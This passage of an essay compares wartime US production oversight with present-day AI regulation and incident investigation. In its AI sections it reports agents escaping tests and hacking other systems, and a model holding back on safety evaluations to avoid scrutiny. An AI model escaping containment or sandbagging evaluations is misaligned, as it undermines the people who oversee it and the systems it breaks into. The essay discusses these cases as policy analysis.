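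Outsiders also lack a total to compare the cases against, as the Board had with its 4,694 ships. Nineteen cases could mean a very high or very low rate of misbehavior, depending on how many tasks the agents carried out and how hard OpenAI looked. If most of the cases come from May and June, the agents may have become safer since, or the company may have searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the cases, since a company that publishes nothing will look safer. But OpenAI chooses which incidents to disclose, whereas a shipyard in 1943 could not keep a broken ship off the Board's list.

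### Whether anyone independent investigates

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have an independent board that routinely investigates AI incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These are mostly incidents involving death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized summaries, which might reveal a trend but would not let engineers elsewhere learn from a particular failure.

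The European Union requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its Commission can demand information. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission would also be deciding whether the companies broke the rules, which is a different task from finding out why the agents escaped, and companies that expect a fine will be careful about what they volunteer.

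The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board offers a way around this. It investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, and it can subpoena records and take possession of wreckage. Manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work, but the Safety Board writes the conclusions, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar board for AI could let a company's engineers help with an investigation without letting them decide the outcome. It would have to withhold some details, because a full account of how an agent broke into a server could teach other people to do it, a risk that reports on cracked hatch corners did not pose.

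The strongest objection to a similar inquiry into an AI model is that it would take too long. The Board of 1943 took more than three years, and it was studying a ship design that yards built about 2,700 times. An inquiry into Mythos 5 would end long after Anthropic had replaced the model. Still, agents from two competing companies escaped from tests within months of each other, so at least some causes probably outlast a particular model. Crack-stopping straps are also a fair precedent for acting before the cause is known. A company that does not yet understand why its agents leave a test can still disconnect the test from the internet, which the UK institute had not done.

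## Remedies and their cost in speed

The Truman Committee could publicize a fault, but the Army, the Navy, the president or a court had to act on it. Some acted within days and others took years. Producers complained that the scrutiny slowed them down, and opponents of AI regulation now make a similar complaint.

### Publicity

Publicity was the one remedy the committee controlled. It worked quickly on the Army camps because the War Department wanted the bad press to stop and could change its own rules for awarding contracts.

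Public criticism did less to speed production when nobody could fix the fault quickly. In July 1943 the committee reported on the Curtiss-Wright plant that built the Navy's Helldiver dive bomber. Production had begun in September 1942, and the company had not yet made one plane that the Navy considered usable in combat, according to the passages Time printed. It had spent $12,448 on advertisements calling the Helldiver "the world's best dive bomber." The report embarrassed the company, but the Navy already knew what was wrong and was working through a long list of changes. Helldivers first went into combat that November, and it is hard to say whether the report got them there sooner.

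### The B-26's wing

The B-26 Marauder, a fast twin-engine bomber built by the Glenn L. Martin Company of Baltimore, had small wings for its weight. It therefore had to land fast, and new crews crashed many B-26s in training. In the story that Truman and his biographers told, he asked Glenn Martin why the company didn't lengthen the wings. Martin answered that the plans were too far along and that he already had the contract. Truman replied that the committee could make sure he lost it, and Martin gave in.

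The U.S. Army Air Forces' *Case History of B-26 Airplane Project* (1945) gives a different account, in which the Army chose the plane from drawings in 1939, before one had flown, to save the time it normally spent on experiments. The Army accepted the first B-26 in February 1941, and its engineers soon began to study a larger wing. On 5 September 1941 it told Martin to lengthen the wingspan from 65 feet to 71.

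If Truman confronted Martin after the training crashes of 1942, as the story implies, the Army had already ordered the new wing months earlier. An earlier meeting is possible, since the committee existed from March 1941, but Martin delivered only 188 B-26s that year and there was much less of a scandal to investigate. The Army's historians never mention the committee in their account of the B-26. That account is short, but Army historians at the same headquarters quoted the Senate report in their history of the Lockland engines, so they did not routinely leave out Senate investigations.

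Truman could still have sped up a change the company was slow to make. The first plane with the longer wing from Martin's Baltimore plant was the 982nd built there. Martin's two plants had delivered 1,024 planes in total by the end of 1942, so the wing reached the production line about sixteen months after the order.

Truman was right that the B-26's wing was too small. Peyton Magruder, who designed the plane, admitted this in a 1964 letter, which a B-26 history site reprints as *Related to Truman Committee*. He had designed the wing for a top speed of about 400 miles an hour, but the engines he wanted were not available in time, and with the ones he got the plane reached 324 miles an hour. He wrote that the company should have enlarged the wing immediately, but there was no time to redesign everything.

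The longer wing did not solve the problem by itself, because the Army kept adding armor, guns and fuel. The first plane weighed 27,000 pounds and had a 602-square-foot wing, a load of about 45 pounds per square foot. By June 1943 the long-winged version could weigh as much as 38,200 pounds, or about 58 pounds per square foot of its 658-square-foot wing. The B-26 later had one of the lowest loss rates of any American bomber in Europe, probably largely because of better training and tactics.

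The Army could also force changes itself. It grounded every B-26 in April 1941 when the landing gear began to fail. A year later, a board under Major General Carl Spaatz spent four days examining the plane and found it unfit for operations in its current form. The board listed the changes needed for safety and recommended that production continue in the meantime.

The Army also found it hard to cancel the B-26. It accepted a June 1943 conference's recommendation to hold Martin's Baltimore plant to 150 B-26s a month until the plant could switch to another bomber, and to move Martin's Omaha plant to the B-29. But in January 1944 it authorized another 450 B-26s, largely to keep the Baltimore plant busy through the year. The two plants averaged 160 planes a month in 1943 and 195 a month in the first four months of 1944. Cancelling a contract would have idled thousands of trained workers whom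 the Army needed, so Truman's threat to Martin was weaker than it appears in the story.

### The War Production Board

In 1941 nobody below the president was in charge of war production. The Office of Production Management had two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman, and a separate board divided up scarce materials. On 13 January 1942 Roosevelt announced that a new War Production Board would have the final decision on buying and production. Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, would head it. The committee's first annual report, which attacked the old arrangement, came out two days later.

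The U.S. Senate Historical Office writes that the committee's findings spurred the change, and some newspapers at the time thought the report had forced Roosevelt to act. The timing fits that account, since officials usually saw the committee's drafts in advance. But Pearl Harbor had been attacked only five weeks earlier, and Bernard Baruch, who had run the equivalent board in the First World War, had long wanted one person in charge. Roosevelt had also set up new production agencies in May 1940, January 1941 and August 1941, so another was likely soon. The committee probably affected the date of the announcement more than the decision itself.

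The committee's complaints continued under the new board. Many of the board's officials were "dollar-a-year men," executives who took a token government salary while their companies went on paying them. By June 1942 the committee was blaming them for delays in war work. Nelson also let the Army and Navy place their own contracts, although he had the authority to overrule them.

### Taking back profits

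The government ordered many things that companies had never made, so a price that looked fair in 1941 could turn out to be very high once a plant had learned the work. In April 1942 Congress allowed the armed services and the Maritime Commission to reopen contracts and take back excessive profits, a process called renegotiation.

The House Naval Affairs Committee's *Testimony of Harry J. Defoe* (1943) gives a small producer's view of the Navy's efforts to recover profits. Defoe ran a family shipyard in Bay City, Michigan. In 1942 it built 33 small vessels for the Navy at a cost of $15.3 million and made $5.1 million in profit, or 33 percent of cost. The Navy's price adjustment board wanted $2.5 million back.

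Defoe did not dispute these figures but objected that wartime taxes would take most of the profit anyway. After tax the partners would keep $734,756, and he calculated that the board's demand would bring the government only $309,993 more than taxes alone would, or 12 cents for each dollar the board recovered.

He also thought renegotiation punished efficiency. His yard had worked out how to build submarine chasers upside down and roll them over, and he said it sold them for $75,000 to $90,000 less than anyone else. By his figures, the Navy would have saved about $2 million on the 25 the yard built in 1942, nearly as much as the board wanted to take back. He had also agreed to cut his prices before the board took up his case.

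Warren Magnuson of Washington, who was presiding, was unmoved. "After all, this is all taxpayers' money that is going to you," he told Defoe. The partners had about $600,000 invested in the yard and had earned more than that in a year, after tax, entirely from government orders.

Magnuson's argument supports a limit on profits, and Defoe's is a good reason to let efficient firms keep more than wasteful ones. In February 1944 Congress moved partway toward Defoe's position by exempting companies with less than $500,000 a year in war business and telling the renegotiation boards to give weight to efficiency, though it still based the calculation on pre-tax profits. Renegotiation recovered roughly $10 billion during the war, much of which taxes would have collected anyway.

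Renegotiation dealt with price, and a board could take the same sum from a good shipyard as from a bad one. It may have helped quality indirectly, because a firm that kept only 12 cents of each extra dollar had little to gain by skimping on materials. The firm could still be tempted to ship bad work to meet a schedule.

### What each remedy achieved

Prosecution was the slowest remedy and usually ended in less than the government wanted.

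| Remedy | Who could use it | Main case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The committee | Army camps | New rules for contracts within months, under pressure from several sides |
| Threat to cancel | The Army or Navy | B-26 wing | The Army had probably ordered the change already, and it took about sixteen months |
| Reorganization | The president | War Production Board | One head for production, but the committee was criticizing his staff by June |
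| Renegotiation | Price adjustment boards | Defoe's shipyard | $2.5 million demanded, worth $309,993 after tax |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department and the Army | Cable, steel and engines | A $10,000 corporate fine, an acquittal and three dismissals |

The quickest corrections came from officials who already had authority over the work and a reason to use it. At Lockland, the Army cut the plant's rating less than two weeks after Robert Lovett's board arrived.

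### What oversight cost in output

Defoe told the House committee that he had spent more than a month on renegotiation, "counted by actual hours," and that three other senior people had each spent at least as long. He called this a "definite and positive hindrance to the war effort." Four months of top managers' time was a lot for a firm with only five partners, one of them a lawyer in New York.

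But his evidence suggests that the yard coped with the paperwork. It won a contract for 28 destroyer escorts in November 1942, had steel by December, and expected to deliver the first ship the week after he testified in June. He contrasted this with another yard that had received about $12 million from the government to build a plant and was far from finishing its first ship. Defoe might have been faster without the paperwork, but other things evidently affected speed more.

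Stopping production to correct faults could reduce output much more, as it did at Lockland, where the plant fell 1,190 engines behind schedule in two months. Some of that shortfall came from letting the faults build up.

Faults that nobody corrected in time also reduced output. The Helldiver plant employed 21,012 people in July 1943. If it had averaged only half that number since the previous September, it had used about 100,000 months of labor without delivering a usable bomber. Not all of this labor was wasted, since workers could modify the finished planes, but it was far more than the time managers spent answering investigators. The Navy ordered the Helldiver in quantity before it flew, as the Army did with the B-26, and both services then spent years fixing faults in planes already in production.

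Smaller defects caused delays too. Bad heat treatment of the nose struts contributed to the B-26's landing gear failures in 1941. When Martin's Omaha plant fell behind in 1942, a production committee reported shortages of wings and other assemblies and called for better quality control at the subcontractors. Inspecting a wing at the factory that made it would have taken less time than finding a defect after the wing reached Omaha.

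The government could bear the cost of stopping a production line because it was the buyer and often owned the plant. It could refuse a bad engine, pay the workers while the company fixed its inspections, and give the factory another product to make. Cost-plus contracts covered a contractor's costs even for slow weeks. Contractors also had little reason to fear losing customers to rivals during a delay, since the Army and Navy wanted everything the industry could make.

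An AI company that stops work to fix a safety problem bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival that did not stop. For this reason, some AI companies are asking for a law that would bind all of them.

### The levers over AI companies

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The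 Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. Wright could have faced a heavy penalty under such a rule for its forged inspection reports.

The 3 percent limit is the higher one for companies with annual sales above €500 million. It equals about eleven days' sales, proportionally far more than Anaconda's fine over its wartime cable. A fast-growing company might still find such a fine cheaper than a few months' delay, but it would lose much more if the Commission took its model off the European market.

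The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and has not yet used the strongest of them. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of how their agents had escaped from tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment despite the act's exemption for research. If the exemption covers them, the act barely regulates new models while companies are using them only internally.

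American state laws have much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and does not let the state block a release. Congress might override such laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan House group released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democratic leaders rejected the draft within hours.

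The federal government also buys AI, but it is a minor customer. Google's 2025 contract with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million, about a thousandth of what Google planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The department could require safety tests for what it buys, but a company that disliked the terms could turn down the contract and lose little revenue.

The Commerce Department has a more forceful tool. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order shows that Washington can act against a model very quickly. But when an order is issued without published reasons, the company has little to correct and outsiders can't judge whether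 the danger was real.

David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, argued in September that liability, the duty to pay for harm, should discipline AI companies in place of a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will impose a strict form of liability, letting people claim for harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless.

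Liability leaves companies free to decide how to be safe, and firms with good practices pay less. But it works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause. The new European rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them after a break-in. A disaster could also cost more than the company responsible is worth, and the threat of paying for it would then be too small to deter enough risk. Courts can be slow as well. The last ruling in the government's wartime suit over ammunition came in 1952, seven years after the war ended.

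### Amodei's plan and the case for speed

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government for a way to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They left open when the government should use it.

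Anthropic's chief executive went further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that work on its risks needed time to catch up. On 30 November he proposed a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what it would contain:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
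- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to the companies' safety practices.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the period as 60 to 90 days.
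- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. This is the least developed part of the plan.

The wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no people involved, possibly faster than anyone can check the results. During the wait, a company could still sell the new model and use the old one for research. But if it replaced its leading model every five months, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of research for more than half of its time as the leading model. Anthropic already observes a shorter wait of 14 days.

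Deciding which models count as much stronger would depend on evaluations, so a model that held back on the tests, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety work, might avoid the wait. The embedded evaluators would also need to see what the company's research systems were running, because an outsider can't tell which model wrote a piece of code.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would combine the American rules with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

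Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues, in remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that mandatory tests and audits are fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but a small business that adapts models for its customers cannot. Defoe's testimony gives this some support, since four senior managers lost a month each, which a larger company would hardly have noticed. But Congress addressed that problem in 1944 by exempting small contractors, and an AI law could do the same. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. The burden on small firms would depend largely on whether the law also covered those that modify downloaded frontier models. Safety advocates worry about such changes because they can remove a model's safeguards.

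Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the plan because Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. A slowdown could protect the leading company. The November plan partly meets his objection because the government would be able to block a model, and Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

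Whatever Amodei's motives, delay does a lot of harm if the dangers of AI are small. Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Amodei gives an example of the harm from delay in his September essay: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a three-month delay would lead to 250,000 more deaths.

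Among about 8 billion people, 250,000 deaths equal a 1 in 32,000 chance of everyone dying. A three-month delay that lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than that would, on average, save more lives than it lost. People who consider the risk real will think a delay could easily do this, though Sacks would presumably answer that it might not lower the risk at all. The estimate of 250,000 deaths is also probably too high, because new drugs spend years in trials, so a short delay in building AI models might delay cures by less.

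### Who could stop the work

In 1943 an Army officer could refuse an engine, which then stayed in the factory, where it posed little danger. Keeping an AI model off the market gives less protection, because its maker can still use it. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Blocking a release would not deal with the agents that escaped during tests.

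| Lever | Who holds it | Can it keep a model off the market? | Can it stop training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, in the EU | Doubtful, because of the research exemption |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | No | No |
| Federal order on foreign access | Commerce Department | Partly | Only indirectly |
| Federal purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | No | No |
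| Liability | Injured people, through the courts | Rarely, and after the harm | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | The US government | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary delay | The company | Yes | Yes |

In the United States, therefore, only the companies training a model have a clear power to halt the training, and they sometimes use it. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But a company can drop a voluntary measure when a competitor gets ahead, and Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that one defector is enough to put the public at risk.

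His proposal had not become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority, but one of the scholars Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republican votes.

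## Secret projects and failures the investigators missed

The remedies of the 1940s all began when someone outside a plant learned that something was wrong, so the record is fullest where a worker was willing to write to the committee and its members were free to go and look. That record doesn't show how many other plants did work as bad as Lockland's but had no inspector who complained. A few failures that surfaced late or by other means give an idea of what the committee missed.

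### The works at Pasco

Early in 1943 the War Department took over more than 400,000 acres along the Columbia River near Pasco, Washington, where the chemical company DuPont began building the Hanford plant. Hanford made plutonium, the explosive material in one of the two types of atomic bomb. The Truman Committee noticed the spending and asked the plant's managers to testify.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman on 17 June 1943 about a defense plant that Truman was investigating. According to HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), Stimson said the plant was "part of a very important secret development." Truman told him he needn't say another word. Stimson added that the plant's purpose was secret and "unique."

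The Atomic Heritage Foundation attributes Truman's quick agreement to Stimson's high reputation in Congress. It also writes that Truman had been troubled by millions of dollars going to something labeled only "Expediting Production." That was a real budget heading, and Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson controlled the money.

Truman learned slightly more before he became president, although in most accounts he did not. In July 1943 he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former senator who had become a federal judge in Washington State, that he had heard the land was for a plant to make a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. Nothing suggests that he knew about plutonium or how such a weapon would work. Putting the rumor in a letter was the kind of carelessness the War Department feared from senators.

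Truman tried again in March 1944, and Stimson again talked him out of it. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), written in February 1945, Patterson recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the department had refused. By then the project had about 120,000 people working at its sites and had spent $1.2 billion, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of great waste from constituents.

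The most persistent member was Albert Engel, the Michigan representative who had toured the Army camps on his own in 1941. Patterson met him and two other Republicans on 24 February 1945 and told them that he did not know the nature of the project, but that leading scientists backed it and the country's most capable companies were running it. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. The other two suggested showing him what the department had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant, and Engel indicated that this might be enough for the time being.

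A spy would have learned very little from a table of costs for roads and houses, which were the subject of most of the rumors. The department could have offered the Truman Committee the same table in 1943. Patterson also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main sites. In May, Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took five House members, including Engel, to the Tennessee site.

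Truman got his own briefing as president. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), dated 24 April, Stimson asked to discuss "a highly secret matter" that he had mentioned soon after Truman took office. He and Groves explained the project the next day, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Japan.

The refusals may have done harm even though the bomb worked. From the end of 1944 Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air over the surrounding farms, and the people living there did not learn how much until 1986, when the Energy Department opened some 19,000 pages of records. Senators on a tour in 1943 could not have found the releases, which had not yet begun, but a committee with a continuing right to ask questions might have. In 1946 Congress created a joint committee on atomic energy, with eighteen members, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it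 "fully and currently informed." The committee had the access that Truman lacked, but over the years it promoted nuclear power more than it questioned it, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Submarine captains complained about the Mark 14 torpedo from the first months of the war. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed it, and the Bureau's own station at Newport, Rhode Island, built and tested it. The torpedo had three faults, and each hid the next.

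In peacetime practice, the Navy replaced the explosive with water so that the torpedo would float at the end of its run and crews could reuse it. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, crews also set it to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging the ship. These exercises therefore tested neither the warhead nor the exploder that sets it off, and a torpedo that ran too deep looked like a success. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Newport had concluded from its own tests in October 1941 that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but had not told the submarine commands.

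Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines based in western Australia in May 1942, sent the captains' reports to the Bureau and got no useful answer. In June he had the submarine *Skipjack* fire a torpedo, set to run ten feet deep, at a fishing net 850 yards away, and it cut a hole 25 feet down. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedo properly, but it ran its own tests again and conceded in August that the torpedoes ran too deep.

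Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, they began to explode too early or not at all. The exploder was supposed to sense the magnetic field of a steel hull and fire beneath the keel, where the damage would be greatest. But the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and the Bureau had developed the device in North American waters. In one attack, the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers, and seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked permission to switch it off, and the Navy refused.

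Some captains switched the magnetic device off anyway, once they were out of sight of land. They then exaggerated the size of the ships they had attacked, to explain why they had used so many torpedoes on each. This hid evidence that might have proved them right. In 1942 the Pacific submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed 211 ships, according to Defense Media Network, but Japanese records examined after the war showed 109. That is about thirteen torpedoes for each sinking, compared with about seven based on the claims.

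With the magnetic device off, the torpedo relied on a pin that fired the charge when it struck the hull. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had submarines fire torpedoes at an underwater cliff, and his engineers dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates from a crane. A square hit usually jammed the pin, while a glancing blow often set off the charge, so well-aimed torpedoes were more likely to fail.

| Fault | Who demonstrated it | When the Navy acted | Time since Pearl Harbor |
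|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Lockwood, with a net | August 1942 | 8 months |
| Magnetic device fired early or not at all | Captains on patrol | June 1943 | 18 months |
| Contact pin jammed on a square hit | Lockwood, with a cliff and a crane | September 1943 | 21 months |

The dates come from NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

The Bureau had some excuse, since torpedoes were scarce and cost about $10,000 each, and some captains did shoot badly or too cautiously. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, reports that Navy leaders blamed poor seamanship, and that estimates of the Mark 14's failure rate range from 50 to 80 percent. But even at 50 percent, ten live shots would have had about a 95 percent chance of producing at least three failures. Those shots would have cost around $100,000, while the Navy fired some $14 million worth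 of torpedoes in the Pacific in 1942.

*A New Perspective*, in The Submarine Review, disputes this account of the Bureau. It argues that new information will force historians to rewrite much of that history, and that the written record gets the sequence of events wrong. That might change how much blame the Bureau deserves for the delay, but it is unlikely to change the test results.

The Truman Committee seems never to have taken up the torpedo. Submarine officers did not write to senators about secret weapons, and a senator could not have told whether a miss was due to a faulty torpedo or poor aim. Lockwood could find out because he had submarines, torpedoes and the authority to use them in a test. He did not need the Bureau's agreement to run it, and the Bureau could hardly dispute the result.

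### Port Chicago

On the night of 17 July 1944 an ammunition ship blew up at Port Chicago, a Navy loading pier northeast of San Francisco, and killed 320 people. HISTORY.com's *An ammunition ship explodes in the Port Chicago disaster* (2009) blames poor procedures and lack of training. Most of the dead were Black sailors, who loaded bombs and shells around the clock under white officers.

People inside the Navy had seen the danger. Mare Island, the naval base that controlled the pier, had set a target of ten tons an hour for each hatch. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that division officers regularly complained about the loading rate, but the officer in charge of the pier still tallied each crew's speed on a chalkboard. Commander Paul Cronk, whose Coast Guard detail supervised the loading, had warned that conditions were unsafe. When the Navy would not change them, he withdrew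 his men, which removed one outside check on the pier.

Four days after the explosion, the admiral commanding the naval district convened a court of inquiry. It questioned 120 witnesses in 39 days and cleared the white officers, but it could not confirm what had set off the first blast because nobody on the pier had survived. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, its 1,200-page report implied that the Black ammunition handlers must have had something to do with it. The officer who led the court commanded Mare Island, the base responsible for the pier, so he was investigating his own command.

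The court's findings, reproduced in the online archive ibiblio, describe a week of training for winch operators and daily safety lectures by officers. But *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion*, a later account by the Navy's historians, calls the training "uneven at best" and says growing demand led the command to override basic safety procedures. The station only partly followed the Coast Guard's 1943 rules for handling explosives. The Navy carried out most of the court's recommendations before the war ended, so it could have made the same changes before the explosion.

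The station's wartime history concluded instead that the Navy should not have used all-Black battalions to load ammunition. Soon after the disaster, 258 of the surviving sailors refused to go back to loading. The Navy court-martialed 50 of them for mutiny and convicted them all. Thurgood Marshall, the civil rights lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, took up their appeal and publicized the conditions on the pier. Truman granted clemency in 1946, according to EBSCO's *Port Chicago naval magazine explosion*, and the Navy exonerated the men in 2024.

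There were plenty of complaints at Port Chicago, but they all went up the chain of command that had set the loading rate. A sailor who wrote to a senator risked the same charge of insubordination that the Army's inspectors faced, and a Black sailor in a segregated Navy had even less reason to expect anyone to take his side.

### The general who cleared Lockland

Brigadier General Bennett Meyers told the committee in 1943 that the Army could find nothing wrong at Lockland. He finished the war as a major general and the Air Forces' second-ranking purchasing officer. In November 1947 the same committee, by then under Republican control, was investigating Howard Hughes's wartime aircraft contracts when it began asking about Meyers's own business.

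Witnesses connected Meyers to Aviation Electric, a small parts company in Dayton, Ohio. Time's *Discomfited General* reported that in 1940 he had recommended the company to the president of Bell Aircraft for $1,053,000 of subcontracts. Bleriot Lamarre, Aviation Electric's president, testified that Meyers had put up all the money. A former Hughes executive said that Meyers had told him "he had the same kind of deal with other people." Meyers denied the charges, though he admitted speculating in war bonds, at one point holding $4 million worth, largely on borrowed money.

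The Air Forces had received at least two warnings about Meyers. General Oliver Echols said he had pointedly suggested to Meyers in 1940 that he cut his ties with the company. In 1945 an anonymous letter accused Meyers of buying stock for ten years in companies whose bids he had just received, and the Air Forces lost the letter in the files.

Senator Homer Ferguson, who had also worked on the Lockland inquiry, sent the case to the Justice Department (Time, *Rotten Apple*). In March 1948 a federal jury in Washington convicted Meyers on three counts of procuring perjury because he had ordered Lamarre to lie (Time, *No Defense*, 1948).

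None of this proves that Meyers was dishonest about Lockland, and no witness tied him to Wright. But an officer who secretly owned a supplier had good reasons not to encourage close inspection of suppliers. The committee had never relied on his word about the engines, because it could question the inspectors itself. It had no evidence about his finances, and the people who had read the warnings were his colleagues.

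### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders usually learn about an AI model when its maker announces it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In those seven months, people outside the company and its partners had no reliable way of knowing the model existed. OpenAI left the model's size, its training data and the computing power used out of the technical report it published with the release, citing competition and safety.

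The period before release matters more now that companies use new models as agents in their own research. A senator in 1943 could see farmers leaving their land at Hanford, but there is no such visible sign of a new model, because it runs in the same data centers as the old ones.

Trade secrecy further limits what outsiders can learn. American companies can sue employees who disclose secret training methods. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect an engineer who reveals a secret to report a danger that breaks no law, or one who reveals it to a private evaluator such as METR.

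These are the main rules and proposals that reach a model before its release:

| Source of access | What the company provides | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
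| Agreements with evaluators | Whatever the company accepts | The UK institute, CAISI or METR | Voluntary |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments when training or internal use begins, plus access for embedded evaluators | Government agencies and testers they license | Proposal |

California's rule is the most direct of those in force, but it falls well short of inspection. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the state office gets no access to the model. The office mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. To catch an awkward result left out of a summary, it would need specialists to notice the gap and another source to confirm it. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish, though they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

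### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The European Commission's powers depend partly on a sentence in Article 2 of the AI Act that exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Lawmakers wrote it so that laboratories could experiment without paperwork. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped.

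The case for covering them is that a test in a closed environment is testing in the ordinary sense, and that a company that had not yet offered the model in Europe had not placed it on the European market. According to the act's preamble, a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes also generally doesn't count as placing it on the market, provided the process is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights.

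One argument that the act applies is that the exclusion in the same article does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents ended up on real servers. However, the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and an escape is an accident. A stronger argument is that makers of the most capable models must assess risks arising from their *development* as well as their sale, a duty that would mean little if development were wholly exempt. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's life. On that reading, the act would cover a test on a new version of a model already sold in Europe.

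Much therefore depends on unpublished facts, such as whether the agents ran on versions of models that Europeans could already buy. The act covers a company's own use of an AI system "in the Union," so an American company that uses an unreleased model only in California has a good argument that the act doesn't apply at all. If the Commission proceeds and the companies resist, the EU's courts will decide, which could take years.

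### Classified systems

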